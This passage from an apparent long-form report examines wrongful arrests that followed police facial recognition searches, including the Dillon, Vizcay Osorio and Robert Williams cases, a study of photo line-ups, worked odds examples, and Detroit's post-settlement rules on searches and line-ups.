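Much of this follows the complaint's list of safeguards that the Sheriff's Office allegedly lacked. The list includes a minimum standard for image quality, a supervisor's approval, the scores of all candidates, a record of the images and algorithm used, and a ban on phrases such as "93% match". The independent reviewer is an addition suggested by the experiments on how scores influence people's judgement.

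A careful report wouldn't have been enough if O'Connell had already made up his mind. The plate-reader results were clear, but by Dillon's account O'Connell left them out of the application.

### The lead-only rule in practice

The Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule against arresting someone on a search result alone. Since April 2022, their written policy had called FACES results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the search. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for bringing him a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

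The policy's weak point is the word "solely", because the policy doesn't specify what else an officer needs. The complaint argues that an officer could reasonably think a photo line-up was enough. O'Connell had a line-up, so he could say he had followed the policy. In Richardson's case, the State Attorney's Office said the two line-ups were enough to establish probable cause.

A stricter rule could require some evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, such as a payment, a phone's location or a vehicle sighting. This would sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty person who left no such trace. An agency could make exceptions for emergencies, but O'Connell's investigation was inactive for six months, so there was plenty of time to look for such evidence.

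After Dillon's arrest, two of the agencies said responsibility lay elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision whether to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" the State Attorney's. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said that results are "never 'matches'" and that any officer who made an arrest based on one is liable, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026). The other two forces told ABC News that they couldn't comment on the lawsuit. Under the lead-only rule, each agency can expect the next one to check the result.

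### A Kentucky ruling on arrests from a match alone

A federal judge has now said that the US Constitution also limits how police can use face matches. In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, alleging that Kilmer had relied on a face match and had not properly verified Vizcay Osorio's identity. According to the lawsuit, Florence's policy also treats matches only as leads.

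On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime, according to a Reuters report cited in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found that Kilmer does not have qualified immunity at this stage, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

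This early ruling doesn't establish what Kilmer did. When a court decides whether to dismiss a lawsuit, it assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a trial. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win.

The ruling may also help Dillon and Richardson less than it seems to, since the police in both cases can say that witnesses corroborated the search. The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. That part of the ruling fits Dillon's case better, since Dillon makes much the same argument about the evidence missing from O'Connell's application. A trial court's decision in Kentucky doesn't bind a court in Florida, though a judge there may find it persuasive.

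More rulings may follow, as ID Tech also reports a lawsuit against Fargo, North Dakota, over an arrest that involved a face match. A Fargo police investigation led to the July 2025 arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, and the ACLU lists her case among the known wrongful arrests. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

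### Training for people who never see the software

The analyst who runs a search and the detective who receives the result both have to understand it. Dillon's lawsuit alleges that neither O'Connell nor Walters had adequate training. It alleges that O'Connell's department didn't properly teach officers about look-alikes, poor images, the influence of a precise-looking number, or what to tell a judge. It also alleges that the Sheriff's Office didn't train its staff in how to describe results to other agencies.

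The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office told ABC News the claim that it had failed to train officers was "patently false", and that its training is "unequivocally clear" that FACES is only an investigative tool. The ACLU accepts that the FACES materials warn about poor images, but objects that they leave the decision to the user without explaining how to make it or how good an image has to be.

Both sides could be right, because officers can learn in training that a result is only a lead without learning how to check one. The training may also have been irrelevant in Dillon's case. If Walters used another system, the FACES course didn't cover it. And a detective who gets a result by email doesn't need access to the software, so he may never take the course for its users.

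Stewart and Kukucka describe similar gaps elsewhere, as do the British police inspectors. Going by the earlier tests of training courses, a short course wouldn't make a detective much better at comparing faces. It could more realistically teach what the score means and which records to check before asking for a warrant.

### Why the known cases don't give an error rate

Nobody knows what share of arrests that follow a face search are wrongful, because neither the number of wrongful arrests nor the total is known. Suppose 1,000 arrests in a state followed a search and reporters learned that two were wrongful. The error rate would be 0.2% if those were the only mistakes, but 4% if reporters learn of only one mistake in 20.

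Wrongful arrests can take years to become public. The ACLU gives both the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for 12 people other than Dillon and Richardson. Six of those cases took 11 months or more to become public, and the slowest, the arrest of an Oklahoma woman named Kimberlee Williams, took nearly five years. Yu and Wessler count Williams as the fourteenth known victim in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*. Dillon's original lawsuit put the count at 15 in June 2026, but its list of names includes neither Osorio nor Nick.

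Some arrests are impossible to classify as wrongful or not. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives ran a poor photograph through the face-matching system FACES and arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale. The match had a low confidence rating, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and said he was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he couldn't get enough information about the search to challenge it.

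The known cases probably also overrepresent people with good alibis. Dillon lived 300 miles from the crime, Richardson was at work 400 miles away, and Williams had never been to the state where she was wanted. An innocent look-alike who lives near the crime and was at home alone that night has much less evidence to show a prosecutor. If he pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, the software's match will look correct.

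For the same reasons, the list can't show how error rates differ between groups. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of the people in at least 14 known cases were Black. This is consistent with some systems' higher false match rates for Black faces, but the proportion also depends on whom the police search for and whose photographs are in the gallery.

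According to Dillon's original lawsuit, FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, but not every search leads to an arrest. A search may return nobody useful, or a detective may rule the candidate out. To calculate a rate of wrongful arrests, police would have to record every search, any arrest that followed, and how the case ended. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet would require agencies to keep records of every face search, including as required by the rules on evidence that might clear a suspect. Agencies would still have to link those records to arrests and outcomes, and somebody would have to investigate whether each person arrested was the right one.

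## Witness line-ups built on a face search, and the arrest of Robert Williams

In Jacksonville, police treated a witness's choice from a line-up as confirmation of a face search. Detroit police had done the same with Robert Williams. His arrest in January 2020 was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. When software has searched millions of photographs for the face most like the culprit's, a witness may pick the same person because of that resemblance, so the choice mostly repeats the evidence from the search.

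### From a shop camera to an arrest

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera filmed him from above, and a baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson had spoken to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light, according to the amended complaint that the ACLU and others filed for Williams in 2023.

Five months later, a detective sent stills to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who ran the search, described it in *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She cropped one still and submitted it to three systems. NEC's and Rank One's systems, which always return either 243 faces or none, each returned 243, and the FBI's returned none. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth on the Rank One list, but he wasn't on the NEC list. Coulson testified that she did nothing with that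 information.

She could have treated Williams's absence from NEC's results as a warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that NEC's system would list the real thief in 60% of such searches, but would list only 5% of the innocent people whom Rank One ranked near the top. Williams's absence would then be 40% likely if he was the thief and 95% likely if he wasn't, which would cut the odds that he was the thief by more than half.

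Coulson compared faces feature by feature, including the nose, lips, ears and facial hair. With a poor image she typically looks through about the first 150 candidates, but she couldn't recall how many she had compared that day or whether she had continued past the ninth. She said she doesn't look at the scores below the photographs, though she knew that the list ran from most to least similar. A senior colleague then agreed with her choice. The colleague had received only the report on Williams, without the other candidates, so she couldn't have noticed a better match.

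The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest. According to the complaint, the report did not include Williams's score or the other candidates.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He tried to arrange a line-up for people who had been in the shop, but Shinola didn't want to force its employees to appear in court. Instead, on 30 July, another detective showed six photographs to a loss-prevention contractor who had not been there and had only watched the video. The contractor knew that face recognition had produced a suspect. She compared the photographs with a video still she had brought, while Bussa stood nearby.

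She took seven minutes to choose Williams, according to *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), which was written for Williams's lawyers. Kovera points out that the task was face matching, not a test of memory. Kovera also cites research in which the best cut-off between fast, accurate identifications and slow, inaccurate ones never exceeded 36 seconds. That research tested memory, so taking seven minutes may be weaker evidence of a mistake when someone is comparing photographs.

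The contractor's knowledge of the search is more worrying. In an experiment that Kovera describes, students viewed a line-up without the culprit. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% chose somebody, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be.

| Step | What was compared | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Rank One search | The still and a database of photographs | A weak lead |
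| NEC search | The same still and database | Some evidence against the lead, which nobody used |
| Coulson's choice | The same still and Williams's expired licence photograph | An opinion on the same resemblance |
| Colleague's review | The same two images | Another opinion, without the alternatives |
| Line-up | A still from the same video and Williams's current licence photograph | Another opinion, from someone who had never seen the thief |

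The human opinions had some value, since a careful person can reject a look-alike. But nobody had learned anything about where Williams was or what he had done. He was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, according to the complaint, and Bussa never checked. Bussa also suspected the thief of stealing from other shops, and the police had a number plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams.

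Bussa wrote his warrant request on the day of the line-up. He wrote that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but he left out that she hadn't witnessed the theft. Prosecutors approved the request and a magistrate issued the warrant. Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Hour Detroit's *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the county prosecutor declines cases that have no evidence to corroborate a face match. In Williams's case, which her office had approved, the line-up looked like corroboration.

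### A look-alike among ordinary faces

Most witnesses are better placed to identify a culprit than the contractor was, but even a person who remembers the culprit may choose a look-alike. The July 2026 study *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. One of its four authors, Michael C. King, discloses in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024) that Williams's lawyers were paying him as an expert in the Detroit case.

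Each student learned a "culprit's" face by sorting eight photographs into two piles, four of the culprit and four of other people, until the piles were right. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits. All the photographs were police portraits of Black men.

Five of the six photographs in each line-up showed *fillers*, people known to be innocent. The sixth showed either the culprit or an innocent "suspect", the person other than the culprit who ranked highest in a face search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. Line-ups for the same culprit used the same fillers.

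| Person in the suspect's place | Chose that person | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Top wrong face out of 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Top wrong face out of 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Top wrong face out of 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students chose the innocent suspect only about 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the two smaller galleries, but 2.4 times as often with the largest. As with the passport shortlists, a bigger gallery contained a closer look-alike. The average similarity score between the culprit and the top wrong face rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 as the gallery grew, while the fillers always came from ranks 21 to 25 of the 5,000-photograph gallery.

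Real line-ups may be more lopsided. The Michigan search covered about 49 million photographs, according to the study, but Detroit detectives took their fillers from photographs they had saved. Kovera therefore thinks Williams very probably resembled the thief more than any of the fillers did.

The size of the jump at 24,000 is uncertain, because it comes from 104 line-ups with only six culprits. One or two close lookalikes could account for much of it. The researchers also used the largest gallery only in the second half of the experiment, with new students and two new culprits, and those changes may explain some of the increase.

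The study's conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes has weaker support. Among students who chose somebody, average confidence was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 out of 10 for the three galleries in order of size. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant, and the averages include students who had chosen a filler.

### What a witness's choice adds to the search

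In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, the man found by the search had a 6% chance of being the robber, or odds of 0.06. Suppose a witness now picks him from a line-up. In the study, students picked the culprit 54.9% of the time and the look-alike from the largest gallery 20.2% of the time, so a witness is 2.7 times as likely to pick the man if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Being picked therefore raises the odds to 0.06 × 2.7 = 0.16, a probability of 14%.

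| Evidence added to the search | Chance if he is guilty | Chance if he is an innocent look-alike | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks him (look-alike from 500) | 54.9% | 8.2% | 29% |
| Witness picks him (look-alike from 24,000) | 54.9% | 20.2% | 14% |
| Witness picks him (a near double) | 54.9% | 50% | 6% |
| His phone was near the shop at the time | 80% | 1% | 83% |

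The figures for the near double and the phone are invented, and the table keeps the starting probability at 6%, although gallery size would affect that too. Even if the witness is honest and has a good memory, the choice adds almost nothing in the third row, because the software has already picked the man for the resemblance that the witness is judging.

A detective can check whether evidence is independent of appearance by asking whether an innocent lookalike would be as likely as the culprit to have produced it. A second algorithm, an examiner or a witness would also match the lookalike to the culprit, but he would be no more likely than anyone else to have paid at the shop or left a fingerprint there.

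Independent evidence can still be weak. If the suspect works next door and his phone is near the shop 30% of the time, the phone record is only 80/30 = 2.7 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. It is then no stronger than the witness's choice in the second row.

Some evidence falls in between. A witness may remember the culprit's voice or height, which the still didn't show. A close relative who recognises a man on video is also judging his appearance, but people are much better at identifying faces they know, and a relative may also recognise how he moves.

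### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city did not admit liability but agreed to new rules, which appear in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

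| What happened in Williams's case | What the rules now require |
|---|---|
| Police ran a search over a shoplifting | Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions |
| The line-up relied on the search alone | Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| The viewer had seen only a video | A viewer must have seen the culprit in person |
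| The viewer knew about the search, and the lead detective was in the room | Officers may not mention the search, and somebody who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs |
| A search and a line-up led to a warrant | A search and a line-up together can't justify an arrest or a warrant request without further independent evidence |

Detroit had adopted some restrictions before the settlement, including the limit on types of crime. The rules also require police to attach a search report to any warrant request that names a suspect found by the search. The report or an accompanying form must describe the probe image's faults and list the dates of any other photographs of the suspect in the database. In Williams's case, that list would have drawn attention to his newer licence photograph, which the complaint says the search did not return as a likely match. The line-up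 study cites research suggesting that when a search returns one photograph of a person but not another, the culprit may not be in the gallery.

The report form still has two weaknesses. It has no space for the suspect's rank or score, so a prosecutor might not learn that he came ninth on one list and was missing from another. It also lists "witness statements" among the evidence that can support an arrest, though a statement that the suspect looks like the robber isn't independent of his face, as a statement about a getaway car would be.

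### Fewer searches in Detroit and a new law in Indiana

Detroit police used face recognition 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down*. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure and attributes the fall partly to the settlement. The totals don't show whether detectives followed the line-up rules in the remaining cases. The department must report confirmed violations to a civilian board, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

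The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If the police had no independent evidence, they must tell the prosecutor. It's unclear what the audit found. The findings could matter to people who were convicted, since suspects facing a search result and a line-up often feel strong pressure to plead guilty, according to Williams's lawyer Phil Mayor (Insurance Journal, 2024). The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that line-ups based only on a search led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

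An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police who find a suspect through face recognition from holding a line-up unless other evidence supports the belief that he committed the crime. The law is more specific than the Jacksonville Beach policy, which didn't specify what an officer needed besides the search. Milwaukee's police have stopped using face recognition, but Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* that cases involving its past use are still in the justice system.

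### When a line-up can still help

After Williams's arrest, a police spokeswoman said Detroit did not arrest people on facial recognition alone. She said the investigator had also "reviewed video, interviewed witnesses, conducted a photo lineup", according to Good Morning America. According to the complaint, detectives took no statements from the people in the shop, and the video review and photo lineup used the same footage as the face search.

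Investigators have a better argument when the viewer is a real witness. A robber may leave no fingerprints and carry no phone, so the victim's memory may be the only other evidence. A line-up can also help to clear an innocent suspect. In the study, students passed over the look-alike from the largest gallery about 80% of the time and the culprit 45% of the time. So when a witness doesn't choose the suspect, the odds that the suspect is guilty fall by a little over 40%. But if police dropped every suspect the witness passed over, they would let nearly half of the culprits go.

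The line-up is most useful when police already have independent evidence. The phone record in the example raised the probability of guilt to 83%. If the witness then picks the suspect from the line-up in the second row, the probability rises to 93%. If police have only the face search, the probability after the same choice is 14%.

A witness's choice would be more informative if the fillers resembled the culprit as closely as the suspect does. If the students had chosen somebody just as often but spread their choices evenly over six equally close look-alikes, they would have picked the innocent suspect about 10% of the time instead of 20%. But a line-up of close look-alikes also makes the real culprit harder to recognise. Detroit's rules forbid fillers who look too much like the suspect, including people whose faces a search returned, so an innocent suspect may still stand out. His protection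 depends largely on the supervisor refusing to hold a line-up without other evidence.

Detectives should also compare the suspect with the witness's original description. In another Detroit case, a victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a line-up that followed a face search. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim hadn't described the culprit as pregnant.
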